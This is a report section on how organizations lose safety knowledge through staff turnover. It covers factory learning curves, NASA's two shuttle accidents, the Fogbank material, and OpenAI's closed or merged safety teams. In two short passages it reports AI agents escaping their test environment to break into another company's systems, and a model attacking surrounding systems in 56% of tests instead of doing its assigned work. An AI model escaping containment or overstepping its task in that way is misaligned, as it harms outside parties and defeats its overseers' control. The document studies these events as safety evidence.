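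Forgetting also affects quality, which matters more here than working speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and shows that forgetting affected the gains in quality. A manufacturer that inspects its parts will usually notice when defects return, but an AI developer or regulator may not notice that a safety check has been lost until a model does harm.

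The factory and ambulance rates probably overstate how quickly safety lessons disappear. David and Brachet cite research showing that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Hours per aircraft and minutes per ambulance call both measure speed. A safety lesson can be a fact, such as that single-message tests miss a danger, and a person who has watched a model give out a poison recipe is unlikely to forget that lesson within a few months. Madsen and Desai's results also suggest that knowledge gained from failures lasts longer than knowledge gained from routine work.

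Other differences make the loss more serious than the rates suggest. Workers at Lockheed practiced their jobs on every aircraft. Benkard calculated that building a single version at 40 aircraft a year instead of 20 would have cut the average labor per aircraft by 13%, because more frequent practice would have left less time for forgetting. A lesson about a rare danger gets almost no practice, because staff can repeat a check many times without having to recall the reason for it. A factory can also relearn a forgotten part of its skill gradually with extra labor, but relearning a safety lesson may take another failure.

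The industries differ even more in how quickly they change. Lockheed made few significant changes to its process once production was under way. Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could lower productivity by disrupting workers' routines, so companies kept their existing methods for as long as possible. AI developers replace their models, tools and tests far too often to protect experience in that way. If about 30% of the experience failed to carry over between two versions of one airliner built in the same plants, testers should expect a substantial loss between two generations of AI models, even if nobody leaves the team. But technological change also lowers the value of what departing staff know, as David and Brachet point out, so each departure may do less harm.

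Benkard noted that the three industries in which researchers had then documented forgetting (aircraft, ships and service franchises) were all labor-intensive, relied on learning by individual workers and had relatively high turnover. Safety testing fits this description quite well when it depends on a person's feel for where a model will fail, but not when it involves running an automated test. An AI company that loses its testers is thus likely to keep running its old tests competently while getting worse at inventing new ones.

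None of the monthly rates is suitable for forecasting forgetting at an AI company, but the ambulance study's method would transfer better. To use it, a company would have to record which testers found and corrected each failure, when those people left or changed posts, and whether the same kind of failure returned in later models. David and Brachet could separate the effect of departures from that of fading skills only because Mississippi had kept a comparable record that included a name for every call.

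## Accident inquiries and interviews about forgotten lessons

Accident inquiries and interviews can show which lesson an organization lost and what became of the people who knew it, which production and launch records rarely do. Investigators can read the files and question the staff, and interviewers can ask engineers and officials what their organizations forget. This evidence is more detailed but harder to assess, because investigators arrive after a disaster and interviewees can describe only the losses they have noticed.

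### What NASA had lost between two shuttle accidents

NASA lost two space shuttles and their crews seventeen years apart. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth sixteen days later. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings and foam strikes on earlier flights, but managers had come to accept both because the shuttles kept returning safely.

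The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked in its *Report Volume I* (2003) how NASA could have forgotten the lessons of Challenger so quickly. The Board's evidence suggests that "forgotten" is the wrong word for several of those lessons. The table compares what the Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, found or recommended with what the Board later found. The last column is an interpretation of the Board's account.

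| Lesson of Challenger | Situation by 2003 | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety needs an office with direct authority, independent of the programs it checks | NASA opened an office in 1986 without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on program budgets | Never fully adopted |
| Headquarters, rather than a field center, should manage the shuttle program | NASA moved management to headquarters after Challenger and back to the Johnson Space Center in 1996 | Deliberately reversed |
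| Safety staff should take part in critical discussions | They attended the meetings about the foam, but listened and agreed | Kept in form only |
| Safety oversight needs enough people | Job cuts and outsourcing had removed experienced staff, and one person held at least three safety posts | Lost with the people |
| The launch rate should match the agency's resources | By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left | Overridden by deadlines |
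| Engineers should not have to prove that a flight is unsafe | Managers again expected engineers to prove the danger | An old habit that returned |

Only the loss of oversight staff is a clear case of knowledge leaving with people. NASA had never had an independent safety organization, so it could not have forgotten how to run one. Congress's audit office pointed out this weakness in 1990, and NASA still had not fixed it by Columbia's last flight.

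The 1996 reversal is more instructive because an official who remembered the lesson argued against it. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle program at headquarters, warned that moving management back to Johnson would restore the flawed structure that existed before Challenger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, let him make his case several times and then went ahead. O'Connor resigned after the decision, so a researcher who saw only the resignation and the lost reform might wrongly conclude that his departure had caused the loss.

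NASA's leaders had also begun to describe the reforms differently. In 1991, less than three years after shuttles returned to flight, the agency set a target for annual savings, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and added too many layers of inspection. A 1995 advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. The inspections were still on record as a response to a disaster, but managers now presented them as waste, which closely resembles what Stark calls political framing. Some of the inspections may have been wasteful. A 1994 review found that the first round of savings had come mainly from efficiencies and had not significantly affected the program's capabilities.

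### Staff cuts, budgets and deadlines

The Columbia investigators' summary of the organizational causes lists years of limited resources, changing priorities, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. It does not list staff turnover, which the investigators describe as a result of the budget cuts and one of the ways those cuts weakened safety. They did not say how much each cause contributed to the accident.

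NASA's own shuttle staff fell by 55%, from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, according to figures the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained from the agency. The contractors' workforce fell by 40%. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle dropped from 120 to 12. A hiring freeze for most of the decade meant few younger people arrived to learn from those who were leaving.

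In 1996 NASA gave one company, United Space Alliance, responsibility for most shuttle operations. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management posts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that these changes had removed layers of practical experience that once allowed NASA to check the contractors' work. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, had warned President Clinton in 1995 about losing such checks. Kennedy had used two engineering teams, one from the government and one from the contractor, to catch each other's errors, and Garcia feared that NASA was about to abandon the arrangement to save money.

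The loss of that expertise affected the damage assessment during Columbia's last flight. Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, which earlier tests had validated for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size. NASA's engineers and managers did not know the model well enough to judge the results and relied on Boeing's interpretation. The team described its analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out those doubts when condensing the presentation into a short spoken briefing.

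The clearest link between staff cuts and missing information is in the filming of the launch. Of the three tracking sites that could have captured the impact, one lost sight of the shuttle, one was out of focus and had a badly maintained lens, and the third filmed only the upper side of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed NASA's declining ability to track its shuttles to cuts in budgets and camera teams. NASA had already had one warning about the cameras, when poor pictures hampered the Challenger investigation.

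Deadlines probably influenced managers' decisions about the foam more than forgetting did. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, and any delay to one flight now threatened that date. In October 2002, foam hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. For the first time, managers classified the loss of foam from that part of the fuel tank as less than an "in-flight anomaly", and they set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch. Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's flight, had attended the meetings about that earlier strike. While Columbia was in orbit, she wrote that the argument for continuing to fly had been "lousy then and still is". She remembered the earlier strike, and her questions about the foam were mostly about its effect on the next launch.

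Memory loss is therefore hard to separate from budget and schedule pressure as an explanation. Tight budgets caused much of the loss of experienced staff, and deadlines discouraged people from acting on what they still knew. More experienced NASA engineers might have challenged the Crater results or insisted on photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers could still have overruled them. Several engineers did request photographs, and managers declined to obtain them.

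The investigators wrote of reorganizations that "institutional memory is lost as personnel and records are moved and replaced", though they offered this as a general principle and did not trace a particular lost file. They also found that an organization's culture can persist through reorganizations and the departure of key people. Both happened at NASA, which lost technical experience but remained overconfident. This is possible because newcomers absorb attitudes from their colleagues within months, as in March's simulations, but may need years to learn why a component fails.

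The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to teach new engineers, although it kept a database of lessons that managers could consult if they wished. Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had trained more than 5,000 of its people in the lessons of Challenger since 1996. It also recorded the reason for every technical requirement and kept each director in post for at least eight years. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but the Navy also separated technical authority from the managers responsible for costs and deadlines, so the comparison cannot show how much of that record came from better memory.

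### A material that nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by US submarine missiles. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads. In a 2009 audit, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to manufacture Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff with experience of it had retired or left. The problem contributed to a one-year delay and nearly $70 million in extra costs. The auditors also criticized the agency for not effectively carrying out its plan to reduce this risk, so lost knowledge was only part of the explanation.

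Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original ingredients of Fogbank had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and that modern purification was removing it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered. Even complete records and a full team of veterans might therefore have failed to preserve this fact, though veterans might have noticed sooner that something in the process had changed.

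A similar loss could happen when an AI company rebuilds an old safety test from its written description. If the original test worked because of a software feature nobody had noticed, the new version might match the description and still miss dangerous behavior.

Drawing on interviews with designers at US weapons laboratories, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that skill at designing nuclear weapons could disappear even if all the documents survived. Computer programs could not fully predict how a weapon would behave, so designers relied on judgment to decide when to trust a calculation. They acquired that judgment by working with older colleagues and seeing how designs performed in tests. If testing and design stopped for long enough, no one would be left to pass it on, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this loss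 "uninvention".

They supported the argument with history as well as interviews. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the first US bomb design from spies, but still needed years to build a copy. Much of that time went into producing the nuclear material and building an industry, so the delay can't be attributed to missing tacit knowledge alone. The designers they interviewed also had a reason to stress the importance of their own judgment, since it strengthened the case for continued testing. Reinvention would also be easier than invention, because people would already know that the device could work.

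The Fogbank case supports a moderate version of their claim. The government lost the knowledge and recovered it with time and money. But the people trying to recover it knew it was lost, and they could compare each new batch with the material's required properties. A safety team that has lost its intuitive sense of what a dangerous failure looks like may have nothing similar to compare against.

### Software engineers at a space research center

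Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, studied the flight software department of a national space research center, where the daily work is closer to an AI company's than work on rockets and warheads is. Its engineers do research and write software for about 15 space missions. The researchers chose the department expecting to find good practice, because failures in space are so costly.

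Researchers interviewed ten engineers, whose experience ranged from under five years to more than twenty, about how they collect, record, share and use lessons from failures. The median interview lasted 53 minutes. Two analysts developed a shared set of categories from five transcripts, then separately categorized a sixth and agreed on 92% of it. The study also used five earlier interviews at four organizations in fields such as defense, healthcare and car manufacturing.

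All ten engineers had seen the same kinds of failure recur. Six mentioned turnover as a cause of lost knowledge, and one asked how anyone could train "a team that's changing every six months". Another had joined shortly before her senior colleague left, and was then alone with no experience. Everyone named the same veteran as the person to ask when something went wrong. The department had apparently drifted into relying on him because asking him worked so well.

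Written records did little to reduce that dependence. Eight of the ten said documenting lessons was informal and left to individuals, and half said nobody wrote the lessons down. The records that existed were spread across a code-hosting system, wikis, meeting notes, chat channels and research papers. One engineer said people usually found the right wiki page only if someone sent them the link. The veteran described questionnaires for reviewing failures and applying the lessons to new designs, but no other interviewee mentioned them, and he admitted that people did not use them.

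One of his stories shows that a lesson may not reach colleagues even while the person who learned it is still there. A project manager called him in tears because a satellite would not start. He recognized the fault immediately because the department had fixed it three months earlier. In another case, also not caused by resignations, a team discussed a problem, forgot about it and ran into it again within five months.

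Turnover therefore seems to turn an existing weakness into a permanent loss, because nobody can ask a veteran about an unrecorded lesson once he has left. Every engineer also complained of lack of time, and most of the department's lessons were probably never recorded. Slower turnover would keep unrecorded lessons available for longer but do little to get more of them recorded.

The study has limits. The lead researcher was a summer intern at the center. Two senior employees supplied the list of possible interviewees, were interviewed themselves and coauthored the paper, though their only part in the analysis was checking its findings. Six out of ten engineers thought of turnover as a problem, but the study does not estimate what share of failures turnover caused, because Anandayuvaraj and colleagues did not match recurring failures to the dates when people left.

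### Officials who move and memories that stay within reach

Government interviews show a similar scattering of knowledge, but there is more disagreement about how bad it is. The 100 practitioners in Stark and Head's study came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, where professional civil servants stay in place when governments change. The findings therefore apply less directly to the US, where a new president replaces thousands of senior officials. Interviewees also could not report lessons that everyone had forgotten.

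*Moving On*, a 2019 report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that some British government departments were losing a fifth to a quarter of their staff in a year, counting moves to other departments. If a department loses a quarter every year and the departures are random, only 42% of the original staff remain after three years (0.75³ = 0.42), and many policies take longer than that to produce results. The institute estimated that excessive turnover across the civil service costs £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That sum excludes the cost of repeating an old mistake, which might be much larger and is far harder to estimate.

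These figures count people changing jobs. Official statistics on departures also usually omit moves within a department, which can take someone away from a subject just as completely. But an official who has moved to another department can still answer questions by phone. Corbett and colleagues' view that memory is spread across many people and bodies suggests that such moves may do limited harm, and may even bring useful knowledge to a department that lacks it.

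The Columbia accident shows the weak point in that view. Knowledge about the foam strike was widespread at NASA. Engineers at four centers started work on it without orders, and staff at one center arranged after-hours landing simulations at another. The people who could act on the danger heard little of this, partly because the engineers had little standing with them. Memory spread around an organization protects it only if decision-makers know whom to ask and are willing to listen.

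Stark argues that governments sometimes benefit from forgetting. NASA, for example, had good reason to drop inspections that caught nothing, and a manager who remembered every past accident vividly might never approve a launch. But officials who want to discard a rule often stand to save money or meet a deadline by doing so, so someone without that stake should judge whether the old danger has gone. At NASA, the safety staff who might have made that judgment got their funding from the programs they were checking.

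### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

Knowing that foam destroyed Columbia makes the earlier foam strikes look like an obvious series of warnings. Engineers at the time saw single strikes, each followed by several clean launches, among the shuttle's many constant faults. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, had compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because people playing Russian roulette know the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

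Hindsight also distorts judgments about who should have stayed. After an accident, the departure of anyone who understood the broken part looks like a serious loss. Thousands of people left the shuttle program in the 1990s, and many took equally specialized knowledge about parts that never failed, but no inquiry examines those departures.

Warnings given before the accident are better evidence, since the people who gave them did not know what would happen. O'Connor and Garcia both gave theirs more than six years before Columbia, and a review team warned in 1999 that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk. By 2000, NASA's leaders accepted that staff reductions had gone too far. But NASA's own workforce review had concluded in the mid-1990s that the agency could remove a further 5,900 people from the program without compromising safety, and an outside safety panel found in 1996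 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. The investigators reported both the warnings and the reassurances, and an account that includes only the warnings makes the disaster look more predictable than it was.

Studying only failures can also make turnover look like a cause of accidents when it isn't. Suppose that 80 of 100 hazardous programs lose many experienced staff, that 10 of the 100 later have a serious accident, and that turnover has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still expect to find heavy turnover in about eight of the ten accidents. To learn whether turnover matters, researchers also need to know how common heavy turnover was in the 90 programs that had no accident.

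The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with two Navy programs and a nonprofit corporation that checks Air Force launches, but it chose them for their good safety records, so the comparison is only partly useful. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the shuttle flew 87 missions without a major incident, including many after the deepest staff cuts. Lost experience did not make an accident certain, though it may have raised the risk by an amount that no single inquiry could measure.

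### From old disasters to AI companies

Two papers from 2026 apply accident research to the organizations that develop AI. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take their central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to treat a breach of safety standards as normal because it has repeatedly done no harm. The paper examines Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and finds four mechanisms at work:

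- pressure to produce, which shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution
- false assurance from earlier successes
- structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them
- the erosion of independent oversight

The historical part of this argument is strong because official inquiries documented all three cases in detail. A review of 33 studies also found similar behavior in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which gives some support for a wider pattern.

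The argument has less evidence behind it when applied to AI companies. It is on the public record that the companies write their own safety frameworks and carry out many of the tests themselves, and that safety researchers have left after complaining that products came first. Barkett and colleagues also point to OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that staff had seen similar escapes before and learned to accept them, which normalization would require.

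Their claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA rests mainly on analogy. The evidence for Challenger came from launch reviews, testimony and minutes, but the equivalent records of AI release decisions are mostly private. The comparison is also weak because AI developers often have no agreed standard for how a new model should behave. The shuttle's written specifications ruled out foam damage, so investigators could say exactly when engineers began to tolerate it. Without such a standard, drift is harder to prove and may also happen more easily, because nobody has to break a rule.

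In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use disasters in spaceflight, medicine, aviation and finance to identify "unlearned lessons" about problems such as poor perception of risk and incentives that reward the appearance of safety. By "unlearned" they mean never put into practice, which covers much more than lost memory. They argue that the dangers behind many disasters were well known beforehand, and that organizations had social, political or economic reasons for not acting.

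One of their AI examples has direct evidence behind it. A healthcare system used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. In the US, less has been spent on caring for Black patients than for others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. The example supports the point about risk perception, but it is not evidence that the developers had understood the problem and then forgotten it. Kroll and colleagues illustrate each lesson with selected failures, so their paper cannot show how often the same conditions exist without causing harm.

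Neither paper helps much in predicting the effects of turnover. Normalization does not depend on forgetting, and in a sense it depends on memory, since people grow confident because they remember the times when nothing went wrong. A newcomer who has not lived through those successes might question a practice that veterans accept, or might adopt it without learning that it began as an exception. AI companies could find out which happens more often by checking, in their own release decisions, whether reviewers who were present when a warning sign first appeared treated its return more seriously than those who joined later.

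## AI companies: closed safety teams, departures and what became of the work

The release records that could show what became of a safety team's lessons are private, so outsiders have to rely on news reports, company statements and the accounts of former employees. These sources usually give a reliable date for a resignation or a closure, but they seldom cover what happened to the work afterwards.

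When a company changes a safety team, the team's members may leave or be reassigned, its name may be dropped while its duties continue, or its work may stop. Several of these can happen together, so the table gives the outcome best supported by public evidence in each case. It includes the three pre-2025 cases at companies other than OpenAI as historical background.

| Team or change | Best-supported outcome | What the public record leaves open |
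|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (May 2024) | People left | How much of the research continued |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (October 2024) | People reassigned | Where most of them went |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (February 2026) | People reassigned | Whether anyone took over the team's task |
| OpenAI, safety merged into research (July 2026) | Duties continued | Whether safety staff can still delay a release |
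| OpenAI, Preparedness (July 2026) | Duties continued | Whether it is still one team |
| Microsoft, ethics and society (2023) | People left | Who now advises product designers |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | People reassigned | How much time they still spend on safety |
| Google, Responsible Innovation (2024) | Duties continued | Whether reviews became weaker or stronger |

No one has proven that the work stopped in any of these cases. Outsiders rarely can, because companies do not announce that they have given up a line of safety research, and a spokesperson can usually name another team that does something similar.

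### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

OpenAI's trust and safety head left in July 2023. By December the company had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Superalignment studied how to control future AI more capable than people, and Preparedness tested models for catastrophic risks.

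Superalignment was the first of the three teams to close. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, according to the technology news site TNW (*OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*). A team's work can weaken before the team closes, as Superalignment's probably did. Fortune reported that it never received the promised computing power, according to Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about AI.

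Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best available count of the staff losses. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 staff who had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, about 16 were left by August. If the 14 who left had been a random selection, the chance of losing everyone who knew a particular lesson would have been about 21% if two of the 30 had known it, and about 1% if five had.

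The real risk was probably higher, because the people who left included senior researchers such as John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and their reasons for leaving were related. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. Nobody organized the departures, but shared disappointment can empty a team almost as thoroughly as closing it. His figures are the estimate of a critic who had already left, though OpenAI's statement to Goldman did not offer a different count.

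Kokotajlo said that some of Superalignment's remaining members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, later said that other teams were doing some of Superalignment's and AGI Readiness's research. He also said that about 200 people were working on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Most of them may never have worked with the people who left, so the size of the staff does not show that much of the old knowledge survived.

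OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI reassigned the team's members. Fortune (2024) reported that economic research went to the new chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. Brundage published his conclusion that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. That conclusion remains public, but it is unclear who at OpenAI is responsible for checking whether it still holds.

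Mission Alignment is harder to assess because accounts of its purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cites OpenAI's description of the team's purpose as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, but with only seven employees it can hardly have replaced a research team that was supposed to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If its main task was promoting the mission, it may have held few lessons about how models fail.

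OpenAI moved all seven members of the team to other jobs in early 2026, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Gizmodo noted that he resigned that July. For about five months, colleagues could still have asked him what the team had learned. Closing a team may look harmless when everyone finds another post, but the company may lose their knowledge later, when people who no longer have a team for their kind of work start to leave. The months before they leave are a good time to record what they know.

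In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. WIRED reported these changes from a memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and that the time between releases had shrunk as a result. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

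The duties continued after this merger, and much of the experience remained. Glaese already ran alignment work, and Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI. But knowledge that only Heidecke had may not have been passed on. He had joined in 2021, and his work had included evaluations of dangerous abilities. The same month, OpenAI also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Several experienced people leaving within weeks can do more damage than the same departures spread over years, because those who remain have less chance to learn from each of them.

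### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 to address catastrophic risks, including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess 'catastrophic risks' of AI*). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

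OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original report and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but left its original account in place. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

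The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether three groups of specialists under one head of safety amount to a team. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. His statement doesn't settle the disagreement, because it would describe the earlier merger equally well.

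Institutional memory depends more on whether the specialists still compare results, and whether one person is responsible for judging all of a model's risks together, than on the name. A model that is only moderately good at biology and at hacking might be more dangerous than either score suggests, and specialists who see only their own results could miss this. OpenAI has not published enough about the new arrangement to show whether anyone looks for such combinations.

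Nobody appears to have lost a job, so on either account the duties continued. The clearer problem is how often the leader changed.

| Head of Preparedness | In post | Time in post | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to July 2024 | About 9 months | Reasoning research at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | About 8 months | Healthcare uses of AI at OpenAI |
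| No head publicly named | March 2025 to February 2026 | About 10 months | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 5 months | Self-improving AI at OpenAI |

OpenAI did not publicly announce either of the first two changes. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry* (2024) reported that leaders had told staff about Mądry's move the week before. Candela disclosed his on LinkedIn about three weeks after becoming an intern on a healthcare team. By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising the post at a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). It then hired Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

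The team had three heads in under three years and no publicly named head for almost a third of that time. A count of resignations from OpenAI would miss this turnover, because all three stayed at the company when they gave up the post. By comparison, the set term for a director of Naval Reactors is eight years, though not all directors have served it in full. Short terms do less harm if the staff below the head stay. The team had some continuity of this kind in 2024, when Tejal Patwardhan, an early member, took over its daily management after Mądry's move.

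By April 2025, OpenAI had also created a second place for the knowledge, a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff that oversaw decisions about risks and safeguards. Agarwal chaired it. The group's leaders were to serve one-year terms, to balance continuity of expertise with fresh perspectives. March's simulations showed roughly the same trade-off, with moderate turnover helping an organization that learned fast. But a one-year term covers only one or two generations of models, so a chair may leave before learning whether an earlier decision was right.

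When OpenAI formed its board-level Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it named directors and five technical and policy leaders from its staff: Mądry, Schulman, Lilian Weng, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Within a year, according to Obsolete, only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles.

### Following one duty: the tests for dangerous abilities

The tests in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, are the best case for checking whether OpenAI kept up a duty through the team closures and departures. The tests began publicly, their purpose is known, and they led to a visible decision soon after the latest reorganization.

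OpenAI published the framework in December 2023, while Mądry was in charge. Candela helped prepare its replacement but had left the post by the time it appeared in April 2025. By then a spokesperson had said that several teams shared the work, with separate groups for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had therefore already divided the work among teams before the distribution that the Financial Times reported in 2026.

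Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the April 2025 revision dropped the company's commitment to test models given extra training to make them better at risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such training can reveal what a determined attacker might get out of a model. OpenAI probably dropped the commitment deliberately, since an outgoing head of Preparedness had worked on the new document. The case seems similar to NASA's decision to move shuttle management back to Johnson, when people who knew the old rule chose to drop it.

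The rest of the process continued without a publicly named head. In June 2025 OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the framework's High threshold in biology. That December it described plans for an advisory council on dangerous abilities, starting with cybersecurity, and said the council's advice would inform its tests. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

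In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts then asked whether OpenAI had already passed the point at which its own framework required it to "halt further development". OpenAI had rated its strongest model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one level below the Critical threshold that would trigger a halt. A rule that survives staff turnover can still have little effect if the people applying it read it narrowly, and outsiders could not check the rating that kept the model below the threshold.

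The framework did affect the next model, Astra. OpenAI's staff tested it over a few days in early August and concluded on August 6 that they could not rule out that it had Critical hacking ability. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision the same day.

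News coverage sometimes confused this decision with another pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its research systems more secure. That pause was a response to an accident, whereas the August 7 restrictions resulted from a test that the framework required. OpenAI paused its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, its first, but judged the safeguards good enough for release.

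Testers also seem to have been able to design new tests, not just rerun old ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff were concerned that the material might have leaked into Astra's training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, between June and August. Questioning a perfect score and designing a replacement test both take expertise, and at least part of this work must have happened after the reported breakup of Preparedness.

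OpenAI also says that it repeats earlier attacks on its safeguards to check that the fixes still work, which is the same kind of routine as the invented split-request check. It turned the July incident into a test of whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the systems around it instead of doing the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The new test preserves part of the lesson even if the people who handled the incident leave.

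This is good evidence that the duty survived the reorganization, but it does little to show that the reorganization was harmless. The Astra decision came about a week after the reported change, when the people who had built the tests probably still worked at OpenAI. Any damage would more likely appear a year or two later, when someone has to interpret an odd result and the colleague who saw the last one has left. OpenAI has not identified who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it depended on former members of the team.

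There is also no good evidence that earlier turnover caused the July incident. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools, because it had concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous. A departed employee may have warned about this gap, but no public account describes such a warning. The gap could equally have been a new mistake that a stable team would also have made.

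Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. People who remember why each threshold was set where it is would be especially useful during the rewrite, and three former heads of Preparedness were apparently still available to consult.

### Separate safety teams or safety staff in every team

OpenAI's leaders defend the mergers as a way to give safety staff more influence. Chen's memo called for them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Testers who join a project at the start can change how engineers train the model, and they hear about small failures that nobody would put into a formal report. A separate team that sees the model a week before release can do little except approve or object.

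TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The people writing its assessments may be far from the people building the model. Similarly, many NASA engineers understood the foam strike, but few decision-makers heard about it. Some security departments have moved their specialists into product teams for this reason.

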